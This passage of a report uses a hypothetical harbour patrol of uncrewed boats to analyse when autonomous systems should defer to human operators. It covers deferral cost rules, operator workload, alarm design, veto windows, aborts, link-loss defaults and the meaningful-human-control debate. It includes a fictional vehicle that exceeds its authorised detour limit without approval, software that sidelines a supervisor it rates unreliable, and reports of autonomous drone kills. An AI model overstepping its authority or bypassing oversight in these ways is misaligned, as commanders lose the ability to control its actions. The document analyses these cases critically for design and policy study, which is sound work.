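Dismissing has a lower expected loss than asking when 100p is below 2, that is, when p is below 0.02. Raising the alarm has a lower expected loss than asking when 10(1 − p) is below 2, that is, when p is above 0.8. The controller should ask when p is between those limits.

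| Threat probability | Dismiss | Raise the alarm | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Dismiss |
| 28% | 28 | 7.2 | 2 | Ask |
| 90% | 90 | 1 | 2 | Raise the alarm |

If nobody were available to ask, the controller would switch from dismissing to raising the alarm at p = 0.09, where either choice has an expected loss of about 9.1 units. In this harbour, asking a person can therefore reduce the expected loss by at most about 9.1 units.

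The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters and could reject a smudged one instead of guessing. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rule for rejecting characters and showed how a machine's error rate falls as it rejects more of them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the same paper with the model that assigns a penalty to each rejection. In the simplest version, every error has a penalty of 1 and every rejection has a penalty of c, and the machine rejects a character when its most likely reading has a probability below 1 − c.

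*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the software doesn't need an exact probability to follow this rule. If the limit is 0.8, then 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. Calibration matters most near the limits, and it is hard to get right near the lower limit in the harbour. Of 1,000 past contacts that scored 2 per cent, only about 20 would be threats, so engineers need many records to distinguish a true probability of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

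People may also dispute the costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that people applying such rules usually don't know the costs, and proposes instead limiting how often the classifier may decline to decide. A commander could likewise cap the share of contacts that go to the operator. Rough estimates of the costs still help show which disagreements matter. Raising the cost of a missed threat from 100 to 1,000, for example, moves the lower limit from 0.02 to 0.002 but leaves the upper one at 0.8.

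### When the operator can be wrong

A real operator misses some threats and confirms some harmless boats as threats. If m is the share of threats missed and f the share of harmless boats confirmed, the expected cost of asking becomes:

2 + (100 × m × p) + (10 × f × (1 − p))

The limits then move:

| Operator | Threats missed | Harmless boats confirmed | Controller asks between |
|---|---|---|---|
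| Always right | 0% | 0% | 0.02 and 0.80 |
| Alert | 5% | 10% | 0.03 and 0.50 |
| Tired | 20% | 20% | 0.05 and 0.21 |

The controller still asks an alert operator about a contact at 28 per cent. If the operator is tired, the controller should raise the alarm straight away, because the expected loss is 9.0 for asking and 7.2 for raising the alarm.

Operators identify some kinds of contact better than others, and this formula does not account for that. An operator may recognise a boat's net drum at once on a clear night, while the classifier is right about such boats only 70 per cent of the time. In fog, with only a radar return to look at, the operator may do worse than the classifier. A confidence limit sends both contacts to the operator, who can help with only one of them.

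*Learning to defer* is a way of training software to tell these cases apart. Engineers collect past cases with the true answer and the answer a person gave. They then train a classifier together with a second component that chooses who decides. During training, the software incurs a penalty for the classifier's mistakes on cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on cases it hands over. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to defer when:

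P(person is right about this case) ≥ P(classifier's best label is right)

In the fog, this rule may let a classifier judge a contact even though it is right only 60 per cent of the time, because the person would be right 50 per cent of the time. The rule only chooses between the classifier and the person, so it leaves out the option of sending a boat for a closer look, which would often be the sensible choice.

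### When the people change

Most methods for deciding when a system should refer a decision to a person assume that the person is as reliable at the end of a shift as at the start. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. The share of healthy cases the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. The paper's method also takes account of how far through a session the person is and, in one version, whether the person's recent answers were right.

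The researchers tested the version of learning to defer that tracks recent answers on sorting small pictures into ten categories. They used simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Ordinary learning to defer got 90.4, 91.5 and 93.9 per cent of the pictures right, while the version that tracked recent answers got 93.7, 93.7 and 94.8 per cent. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

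Withholding information about the person's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.4 points. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline, which a navy could also learn from records of past watches. Recent answers mattered more when the person departed from that pattern. Mou and colleagues also report gains on chest X-rays, but they exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the size of those gains is a poor basis for predicting gains in a hospital or a harbour.

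A new operator who takes over at 02:00 poses a harder problem, because the software learned from somebody else's mistakes and may send the newcomer exactly the contacts that the newcomer gets wrong. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing among several people, lists changes in their behaviour and availability among the conditions its analysis does not cover. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a method that learns, during use, who is good at which tasks. The people it chose were much more accurate on the pictures they received than those chosen by a simpler system, which picked someone at random whenever its confidence fell below 50 per cent. The researchers had built large differences in skill into their three groups of annotators, which made good matching especially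 valuable.

Collecting training data also takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge every case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes 2025 work by DeSalvo and colleagues that reduces this work by having only some of the people judge each example. It also lists separate research on people who were not in the training data. For a navy, the simplest preparation may be to have every operator judge the same few dozen recorded contacts before joining the watch.

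Mou and colleagues warn that software that rates its supervisor as unreliable will take over more cases, which weakens oversight if the software is the one in error. They want people to remain able to override it. In the harbour, learning to defer could be used to decide whether the software or the operator labels a doubtful contact. It should not affect requests to block or fire, which go to the operator because the commander's rules require it, not because the operator is more accurate.

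### How many questions one person can answer

On the night of a regatta, 200 contacts an hour pass through the harbour and the controller refers 30 per cent of them. The operator needs 45 seconds for each:

200 × 0.30 × 45 seconds = 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes

An operator who receives 60 requests an hour and takes 45 seconds to answer each one is busy for 75 per cent of the hour. If traffic doubles, the 120 requests need 90 minutes of work, or 150 per cent of the hour. The operator answers 80 of them, and 40 are still waiting when the hour ends.

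Keeping an operator busy even 75 per cent of the time is too much. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay within that limit, the controller could refer at most 56 contacts, which is 28 per cent of 200 or 14 per cent of 400.

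Waiting explains much of the difficulty. Requests don't arrive evenly, and someone working on one problem can't start the next. If requests arrive at random and the time needed to answer varies widely around its average, a standard result for queues gives:

average wait = average answering time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

When the operator is busy 50 per cent of the time, a request waits 45 seconds on average. At 75 per cent it waits 135 seconds, and at 90 per cent nearly seven minutes. If every answer took exactly 45 seconds, these waits would be half as long. At 75 per cent, the average wait plus 45 seconds to answer comes to three minutes, which is longer than the two and a half minutes the operator had to decide what to do about Contact 17.

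The same waits reduce the number of boats that one person can supervise. An older formula, fan-out, divides the time a vehicle can safely go without attention by the time each intervention takes, then adds one. If each boat can go ten minutes alone and then needs 45 seconds of attention, one person can supervise about 14 boats. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the time for each intervention. A wait of 135 seconds reduces the number to about four, fewer than the six boats in the harbour.

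They applied their version to a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent. The largest cause was lost awareness, when an operator didn't realise that a drone needed attention. Under management by exception, which should produce few queues, lost awareness alone still cut the prediction by 36 per cent. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that waits caused by lost awareness grow longer as operators get busier. An explicit request helps if it stands out from the others, because the operator then doesn't have to discover the problem.

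### When every vehicle asks at once

The queue formula assumes that requests are unrelated, but a single event can set off hundreds. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge of requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and waiting taxis added to the congestion.

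Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo told the fleet to pull over and park, then changed the software so that taxis would cross dark junctions more decisively. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the fault seemed to lie in the company's management of its operation, not in the cars' software. Each car was behaving as intended, but the staff had to cope with all of them being uncertain for the same reason on the same afternoon, as the harbour boats would be when fog came in.

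Grouping helps with this kind of surge. If thirty fishing boats leave together without identification signals, one question about the whole group takes far less time to answer than thirty separate ones. The operator needs a way to take a boat out of the group, since an attacker might join it.

Software can also ask less often as the queue grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a language model that can send questions to a limited pool of experts. The penalty for each question includes the delay it will cause to later ones, so it rises with the backlog. Suppose five waiting requests raise the penalty for a question in the harbour from 2 to 6. The controller then asks only when the probability is between 0.06 and 0.40. Once the penalty passes 9.1, or the queue is full, it stops asking and raises the alarm whenever the probability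 is above 0.09.

In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account did not help when experts could clear each request before the next arrived, but it was essential when they couldn't. The method assumes that experts are always right. A navy using it would also have to accept that the software would make more decisions about contacts by itself at the busiest times, when an attack might be most likely.

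### Which request comes first

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, compare two ways for an operator to work through a queue of tasks. The operator can take them in order of arrival or by priority, interrupting a minor task when a major one appears. Interruptions add delay because a person needs time to reorient when switching between different kinds of task.

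In the harbour, handling requests in the order they arrive would be dangerous. A request to confirm a yacht's label at 02:41 would come ahead of the request to block Contact 17 at 02:42:20, though the yacht can wait ten minutes. Priority should depend on how much harm a delay would do and how soon, which isn't the same as the importance of the contact, so a serious request that has twenty minutes left can wait behind a less serious one that must be answered within thirty seconds.

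Some questions also have to be answered before other tasks can proceed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed in pictures of the San Francisco blackout that some taxis were blocking others, so particular cars had to move first. Similarly, if three other tasks are waiting for Boat 2, a harbour display might move the question holding up that boat higher in the queue. The display should also raise the priority of requests as they age, or the least urgent may never reach the top.

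### If nobody answers

If the deadline passes without an answer, the authority table already rules out blocking and firing. If the contact's label is doubtful, the controller can keep a boat nearby and continue watching. Stopping is not always safe, as the taxis showed, and a patrol boat that stops to wait for an answer may leave the pier unguarded.

If no one answers a request, the software might repeat it with a sound after 15 seconds and send it to a second person after 25, before the deadline passes. That person needs to be awake and have authority to answer, so the commander has to name them before the watch.

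A late answer is a hazard because the situation may have changed. If the operator approves blocking at 02:43:20, twenty seconds after the deadline, Contact 17 may have turned away or a ferry may have come between the boats. The software should reject the late approval and send a new request with current facts. The log should record the first request as unanswered, never as approved.

### False alarms and missed alarms

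Experiments on alarms suggest that unnecessary questions do more harm than they appear to, though a cautious designer will set triggers to fire often on the assumption that they do little. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and others had one that was right 60 per cent of the time. The imperfect alarm either caught all 40 faults but gave 32 false alarms, or gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

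| Alarm | Time to report a fault (seconds) | Ability to tell faults from normal readings (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 | 2.61 |

Students whose system gave false alarms did worse than students with no alarm. They took longer to respond even when the alarm was right, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they still agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Students whose alarm missed faults learned to watch the gauge and overlooked only 5 per cent of the faults it missed.

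Even while the alarms were silent, the students with many false alarms steered worse than those with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they had lost faith in the system as a whole. In theory, false alarms should affect only what people do when an alarm sounds, because an alarm that never misses a fault lets them ignore the gauge while it is silent. An earlier drone simulation, reported by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked pilots' eyes. Dixon and colleagues say that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the instruments and away from their other work.

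The comparison doesn't show that misses are better in general. Faults occurred in half the trials, so students with the unreliable alarms had plenty of chances to learn. Missing a fault also did no damage, unlike missing an attack boat.

Some alarms are technically correct but still a nuisance. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes air traffic control warnings that persist after the controller has dealt with the problem, because the software hasn't recognised the solution. Similarly, if the operator has arranged for a police launch to cover the north entrance, the harbour display may keep warning that no boat is there. A button marked "handled until 02:50" would silence the warning until then without switching it off for the night.

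### Graded alarms

An alarm with several levels can show how likely each one is to be real. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students running a simulated chemical plant. All the systems were equally good at detecting faulty containers and gave 68 alerts in 100 trials. They differed only in how many kinds of alert they used:

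| System | Alert | Share that were real | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two kinds | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three kinds | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

With more alert levels, students made fewer wrong decisions, but only because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They missed just as many faulty containers. With three kinds of alert, they ignored nearly all the yellow ones, and about six of those 34 were real. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that the students treated yellow as "normal", in which case a single alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well.

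The harbour operator can point a camera at a contact before deciding, whereas the students couldn't inspect a container. A low-level alert is therefore more useful at sea, but only if someone has time to follow it up. For contacts between 2 and 10 per cent, the controller could move a boat's camera first and refer the contact only if doubt remains.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found a case where graded alerts seemed to hurt performance. Students searched X-ray images of baggage for weapons with help from software that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. At 70 and 80 per cent, simple and graded alerts worked about equally well. At 90 per cent, students with graded alerts did worse than those with simple ones, and worse than the software would have done alone. Each level of reliability had only six participants, so this result is little more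 than a reason to test graded alerts on a reliable system before buying them.

The cost rule justifies a question at a threat probability of 2 per cent, where 98 in 100 questions concern harmless boats. Given these findings, an operator who answers such questions all night may become slower and less accurate than the rule assumes. Engineers should therefore measure operators' error rates at the planned rate of questions and use them to recalculate the limits.

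### Errors that come with high confidence

Suppose the classifier gives an attack boat disguised with fishing nets a threat probability of 0.5 per cent. The cost rule relies on that incorrect figure, so it dismisses the boat without referring it to the operator. Lowering the limit far enough to catch this boat would also refer nearly every fishing boat in the harbour to the operator.

A trigger can catch the error only if it depends on something other than the confidence figure. A conflict between sensors may work, such as when the camera label is "fishing boat" but radar shows a speed that no fishing boat of that size can reach. The software has to compare the two readings before it combines them into one probability, because combining them can hide the conflict. This trigger will miss an attacker who stays at a speed normal for a fishing boat, such as six knots.

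A high-stakes trigger applies regardless of the label. For example, the commander could require the controller to refer any vessel that comes within a set distance of the fuel pier without a booked berth. That distance has to leave enough time to respond. At 20 knots a boat covers 300 metres in 29 seconds, which is less time than the operator needs to answer. If answering takes 45 seconds and a patrol boat needs two minutes to block the boat's path, the distance has to be at least 1.7 kilometres, even when the request goes straight to the top of the queue.

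Detectors of unfamiliar input may also miss the disguise. The authority boundary protects against the opposite mistake. If the classifier is 99 per cent sure that a harmless angler is an attacker, the system raises the alarm under the cost rule without first referring the decision to the operator, but the gun still can't fire until the operator has looked.

Confident errors can also persist because they go undetected. Saketos and colleagues point out that their system receives the right answer only for questions it refers. After a few lucky successes at one confidence level, it could classify that level as safe, stop referring such cases and never receive the answers that would correct it. Their remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows. In a run of 1,000 cases, ten right answers out of ten count as an accuracy of only 41 per cent, and 100 out of 100 as 92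 per cent, so the software keeps referring cases until it has enough evidence. Mou and colleagues describe the same problem with people, since software that has stopped consulting a tired operator can't detect that the operator has recovered.

Random checks are a simpler remedy. On the regatta night, the controller settles 140 contacts an hour without the operator. Referring one in twenty would add seven questions an hour and raise the operator's load from 75 to 84 per cent. If 1 per cent of those 140 decisions are wrong, the checks will find an error about once in 14 hours, far too seldom to stop a particular attacker. They are still useful for measuring how often the controller is wrong despite high confidence, and someone ashore can do them from recordings the next morning without adding to the operator's load.

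## Keeping command when people cannot act in time

The harbour operator can prevent a pursuit only within the veto window, the time between the announcement of an action and its execution.

### A time budget for the veto window

At 00:30, long before Contact 17 appears, the controller announces that Boat 1 will start following a contact in 20 seconds. With illustrative figures, which a navy would have to replace with its own measurements, the time goes like this:

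| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement reaches the screen | 2 | 18 |
| The operator reads it and decides | 14 | 4 |
| The stop order reaches the boat | 1 | 3 |

The operator has three seconds to spare. Now suppose the controller announces a second pursuit, by Boat 3, at the same moment. The operator turns to it only after deciding about the first, so a stop order would reach Boat 3 after 2 + 14 + 14 + 1 = 31 seconds. Boat 3 has already been under way for 11 seconds by then, and its pursuit has started without review. In general:

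time needed for the *n*th action = display delay + (*n* × decision time) + return link

Six simultaneous actions would need a window of 87 seconds.

Fourteen seconds is also only an average. If one decision in ten takes longer than 22 seconds, the window must last at least 25 seconds to give the operator time for the other nine. And the operator may be busy when the announcement arrives. On the regatta night, requests that took 45 seconds each filled 75 per cent of the operator's time. An operator who finished each request before looking at anything else would miss about 70 per cent of 20-second veto windows, even with no other requests waiting.

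The on-screen countdown should end at the last moment when pressing the button still has an effect. When the announcement appears, Boat 1 will move in 18 seconds, but the operator has only 17 seconds to press the button. If the countdown ran until the boat moved, an operator who pressed the button in the final second would be too late.

The controller could delay the second pursuit until the operator has dealt with the first, at the risk of losing the contact. It could also announce actions earlier, though a plan made further ahead is more likely to change after the operator has reviewed it. A missed veto on a pursuit does limited harm because the operator can call the boat back. The harbour's gun requires consent before firing because a shot cannot be undone.

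Some defences must act before a person can respond. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes the rapid response needed to stop an incoming missile as a generally accepted necessity. If the missile will arrive before a person can read the alert, the commander must authorise the defence beforehand or do without it.

### Stopping or changing an action

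Suppose the operator approves blocking Contact 17 at 02:42:40. Ten seconds later the harbour master phones to say that the boat is bringing an injured fisherman to an ambulance at the pier. The operator has four ways to intervene:

| Order | What the boat does | What makes it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops closing in and keeps its distance, ready to resume | A planned way of waiting, since a boat with its engine off drifts |
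| Redirect | Takes a new task or route | A working controller that repeats the order back before starting |
| Withdraw authority | Starts no more actions of that kind | Acknowledgement from every boat, and a rule for actions already under way |
| Abort | Ends the action, locks the gun and moves clear | A route to the motors and gun that bypasses the controller |

Here the operator aborts the block and then redirects Boat 4 to escort the injured man to the pier. Redirection relies on the controller, so it's a poor choice when the controller has gone wrong. The small program that checks commands on their way to the motors and gun can carry out an abort without the controller.

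An order can also get lost. If each transmission has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, and losses are independent, sending the order three times raises the chance that at least one arrives to 99.9 per cent. Under jamming, losses are not independent, because the same jamming can block all three transmissions.

Permission that expires unless renewed is safer than a stop order that might not arrive. Boat 4, for example, might be allowed within 50 metres of a vessel only while it receives a renewal signal every two seconds. If the signals stop, the boat stops its approach, so jamming cannot prevent the operator from halting it. But a brief radio fault or jamming can also interrupt a block that the operator wanted.

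The display has to confirm that Boat 4 has carried out the abort:

| Time | On the screen | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| 02:42:55 | Abort sent | The operator pressed the button |
| 02:42:56 | Received by Boat 4 | The order arrived |
| 02:42:58 | Boat 4 reports turning away | The boat's own instruments show a turn |
| 02:43:05 | Boat 1's radar shows the gap widening | A separate sensor agrees |

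If the display showed "aborted" at 02:42:55, the operator might turn to another boat while Boat 4 carried on. The display includes the last line because a boat with a faulty compass can report a turn it hasn't made. If any line is late, the display should sound an alert and offer another option, such as a radio warning to the other vessel.

### When the link fails

A boat that loses its link needs a default, and each of the usual choices can go badly:

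| Default | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The harbour stays covered | The boat acts on old information and nobody can correct it |
| Hold position | The operator knows where to find it | It uses fuel, may obstruct traffic and is an easy target |
| Return to base | The navy gets the boat back | Its area is left empty |
| Stop | It starts nothing new | It may drift into the ferry lane, or someone may seize it |

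When Boat 6 turns for home at 02:43 under its five-minute rule, it leaves the south entrance uncovered while Contact 17 is still heading for the pier. An attacker who jammed all six boats for five minutes would send the whole patrol home.

The commander could reduce that risk by giving each function its own default. The gun locks at once. Patrolling and collision avoidance continue, and the boat returns only when fuel runs low. A boat that was closing in on a vessel drops back and follows it. When it reconnects, each boat reports what it did and discards any order whose deadline has passed.

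A bolder default lets the machine exceed its limits if the mission seems to require it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, and it informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

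For a wounded soldier, that may be the right result. But the approval came too late to authorise the decision, and the vehicle would already have been on the detour when a refusal arrived. The commander could have settled this by adding "If you can't reach me, accept up to 10 per cent" to the original order. Under the harbour's rules on force, by contrast, a boat never gains authority by losing contact. Because the scenario is invented, it illustrates what Hepworth and colleagues would accept from a machine but is not evidence that a machine could do it.

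### Whether command requires live intervention

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of the non-governmental organisation Article 36, who in 2013 called for such control over "individual attacks". On this view, a person must be able to supervise and stop each use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

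Hepworth and colleagues list four elements common to definitions of meaningful human control: a trained operator with clear information, a means of intervening with enough time to understand and decide, thorough testing, and accountability. Judged by the second element, the operator has control over the first pursuit at 00:30 but not over the second, simultaneous one, although the display offered a stop button for both.

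The strongest reason to want a live supervisor is that things change after launch. A soldier surrenders, or a family drives into the area. Someone who is watching and has a working link may be able to stop the attack.

The opposing side holds that people exercise command before launch, by setting the mission's purpose and limits and answering for the result. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) calls some definitions of meaningful human control "bans in disguise" because they rule out ever using a weapon without live oversight. Wood compares a weapon used this way to a thermostat that its owner can set only in the morning. If the owner forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is coming, and the room is too cold for them, the thermostat was still under the owner's control and the owner is to blame. Wood argues that a weapon can likewise "extend" its user's will if the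 user has set its targets and limits, even when nobody can call it back.

The comparison works best where the user knows the surroundings. The thermostat's owner knows the room and could have remembered the guest. Someone who sends a weapon into an area of several square kilometres may have no way of knowing who will be there. But Wood is right that a person beside a stop button isn't necessarily in control, as the second pursuit shows.

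### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They base it on mission command, a practice in many Western armies where commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how. The commander would give a machine a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk. The machine would choose its own actions within them and report when it reached a threshold.

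One argument for this is that live control depends on a radio link, which an opponent will try to break. Another is that waiting for a person to decide loses the advantage of the machine's speed. Hepworth and colleagues overstate the loss when they find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet demands for control. The harbour boats would still keep sailors out of danger and patrol all night even if every shot needed approval.

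A more serious difficulty is that mission command relies on subordinates who understand what the commander wants. The chapter by Hepworth and colleagues includes an assessment, drawn from earlier work by Bunker, of whether machines can meet six of the main principles of mission command. The answer is yes for accepting risk, no for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for the other four, which include understanding the commander's intent and showing disciplined initiative.

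Hepworth and colleagues reply that a commander can gain confidence in a machine through testing and joint training, even though the machine can't return that trust. This answer is reasonable for choosing routes, which engineers can test thousands of times, but much weaker for deciding whether a stranger in a boat intends to attack.

The two sides also disagree about accountability. Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons create no gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their deployment. Deveraux argues that people always control these weapons, since they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. But that is true of any weapon, even one that someone launches recklessly, so it doesn't distinguish good command from bad.

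Deveraux's practical proposals do more to separate them. The people who plan or launch such attacks would need certified training. A commander could authorise a launch only after the planning process was complete, and a checklist would require limits suited to that mission. After an unintended attack, investigators would share their findings with the weapon's developers and trainers, possibly through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

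In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) objects that such arrangements fail in the cases that matter most. Once jamming cuts off a drone, only the instructions given before launch count, and nobody can verify what the drone saw. International criminal law focuses on intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills someone unforeseeably is unlikely to face prosecution. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states and liability for manufacturers.

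Defenders of prior command can answer that the commander may be at fault for the launch itself. A commander who sends a weapon into an area without finding out who is there has done something wrong, regardless of who dies. This answer depends on having a record of what the commander knew at the time.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), an earlier chapter with the same main title, introduced the term and proposed the advance control directive as a way to create such a record. It resembles the advance care directive in medicine, which sets out how a patient wants to be treated if they can no longer decide. An advance control directive would set out what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast or too slowly for people to supervise, or when too many systems act at once. The responsible people would write it with expert advice and without time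 pressure.

People would first have to experience, in simulation, what they were authorising. Engineers would slow down simulations of fast systems, such as a defence against cyberattack, so that people could work through each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones, such as a vehicle that spends weeks watching the seabed. For a swarm, they would run many simulated missions and show people how widely the results varied. The Ocius Bluebottle, an Australian uncrewed surveillance boat, already handles slow missions in a related way. It crosses the ocean by itself, and people take over remotely for tasks such as avoiding a collision.

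For the harbour, part of a directive might read:

- **When it applies:** Between 22:00 and 06:00, if a boat has lost its link and a vessel is heading for the fuel pier at more than 15 knots.
- **Allowed:** Follow and hail.
- **Forbidden:** Block or fire.
- **When it ends:** At 06:00, when the link returns, or if visibility falls below 500 metres.
- **Anything else:** Keep patrolling.

The medical comparison is weak because patients make choices about their own bodies, while a commander makes choices about other people, who haven't consented. The commander's directive can show that someone thought carefully beforehand, but it lacks the moral authority of a patient's wishes.

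An opponent will also look for situations that a directive's writers missed. The last line of the harbour directive is the best protection against this, because it stops the boat from extending a rule to an unforeseen case. It also means an attacker who approaches at 14 knots won't trigger the directive. Devitt offers a method for writing directives and leaves the limits, prohibitions and risk assessment to whoever writes each one.

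### McFarland's legal argument

Neither side can point to a rule that settles the question. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, which summarises an argument published in 2022, McFarland finds that the law of armed conflict specifies no fixed type or degree of intervention. It does place duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, so they must be able to intervene enough to meet those duties. They therefore need enough information about the attack and the weapon's behaviour and surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does as circumstances change.

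The duty does not seem to require a live link, since McFarland notes that armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer in flight and mines that nobody watches. McFarland treats it as a duty to manage risk by watching for developments that make a violation more likely and responding to them. The risks peculiar to autonomous weapons include complex software, situations the developers didn't prepare the software for, and "runaway failure", in which nobody can stop a weapon that has gone wrong.

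The longer a search lasts, the more likely civilians are to enter the area during it. If they arrive unexpectedly, at random moments, on average once every ten hours, the chance of at least one arrival is about 1 per cent during a six-minute search and about 39 per cent during a five-hour search. A commander with no link might accept the first risk in a remote place but could hardly accept the second. A shorter time limit would reduce that risk without requiring a radio link.

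McFarland sets no figure for acceptable risk and acknowledges that the required capacity to intervene is hard to quantify, so both sides can accept the argument and still disagree about a particular launch. But they would at least both be arguing about how much could change before the weapon strikes and what the people responsible could do about it.

### The drones used in Ukraine

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reported a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, with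 no link to an operator and no video sent back. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy told the magazine. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for the deaths and that the Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules require a person to verify targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. A drone maker has an interest in showing that its products work, so the account deserves some caution.

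If the account is accurate, nobody had a veto window, a means of intervention or a status display once the drones were on their way. All human control lay in the decision to launch. The person who made that decision would have needed to know at least the following:

1. **Who was in the area, and how old that information was.** Suppose the last reconnaissance pictures were 30 minutes old and the drones would search for 10 minutes. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers 3.3 kilometres in that time, so an area that looked free of civilians could have had some in it by the end unless its surroundings were empty too.
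2. **What the drones would attack.** "Everything it sees" could mean any person or vehicle, or only objects that the software recognised as military. In the first case, civilians' safety depended entirely on whether they were in the area. In the second, it also depended on the software's error rate on that terrain, which can be far higher than in familiar places, as Shaya's radar tests showed.
3. **What would keep them inside the area.** A drone that loses satellite navigation may be unable to tell when it has crossed the boundary. The launcher also needed to know how far away the nearest Ukrainian troops were.
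4. **What would end the attack.** A drone that finds no target might land, crash or return, and an armed drone lying in a field stays dangerous.

The person who launched the drones could not have found out beforehand whether a particular soldier would be wounded or trying to surrender when a drone arrived. Limits on area and time make such an encounter less likely, but the drones would still need some way to recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier to avoid attacking one. This is the best argument for keeping a live link when people are the targets.

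Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a Russian drone strike on a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that the drone then chose its final target, such as a propane tank. The drone had a camera but no antenna. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering, and asks who intended their deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target but no particular victim.

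These operators set limits beforehand, including a precise destination, but the limits protected nobody. Anyone who targets a filling station in a city should expect to find people there. Wood's argument assumes that those who deploy such weapons are trying to obey the law, so Wood could reply that the fault lay in the choice of target and would have been the same with a piloted drone. That may be so, but a pilot watching the video would have had a last chance to turn the drone away.

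The two attacks also cast doubt on the remark by Hepworth and colleagues that it was hard to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use.

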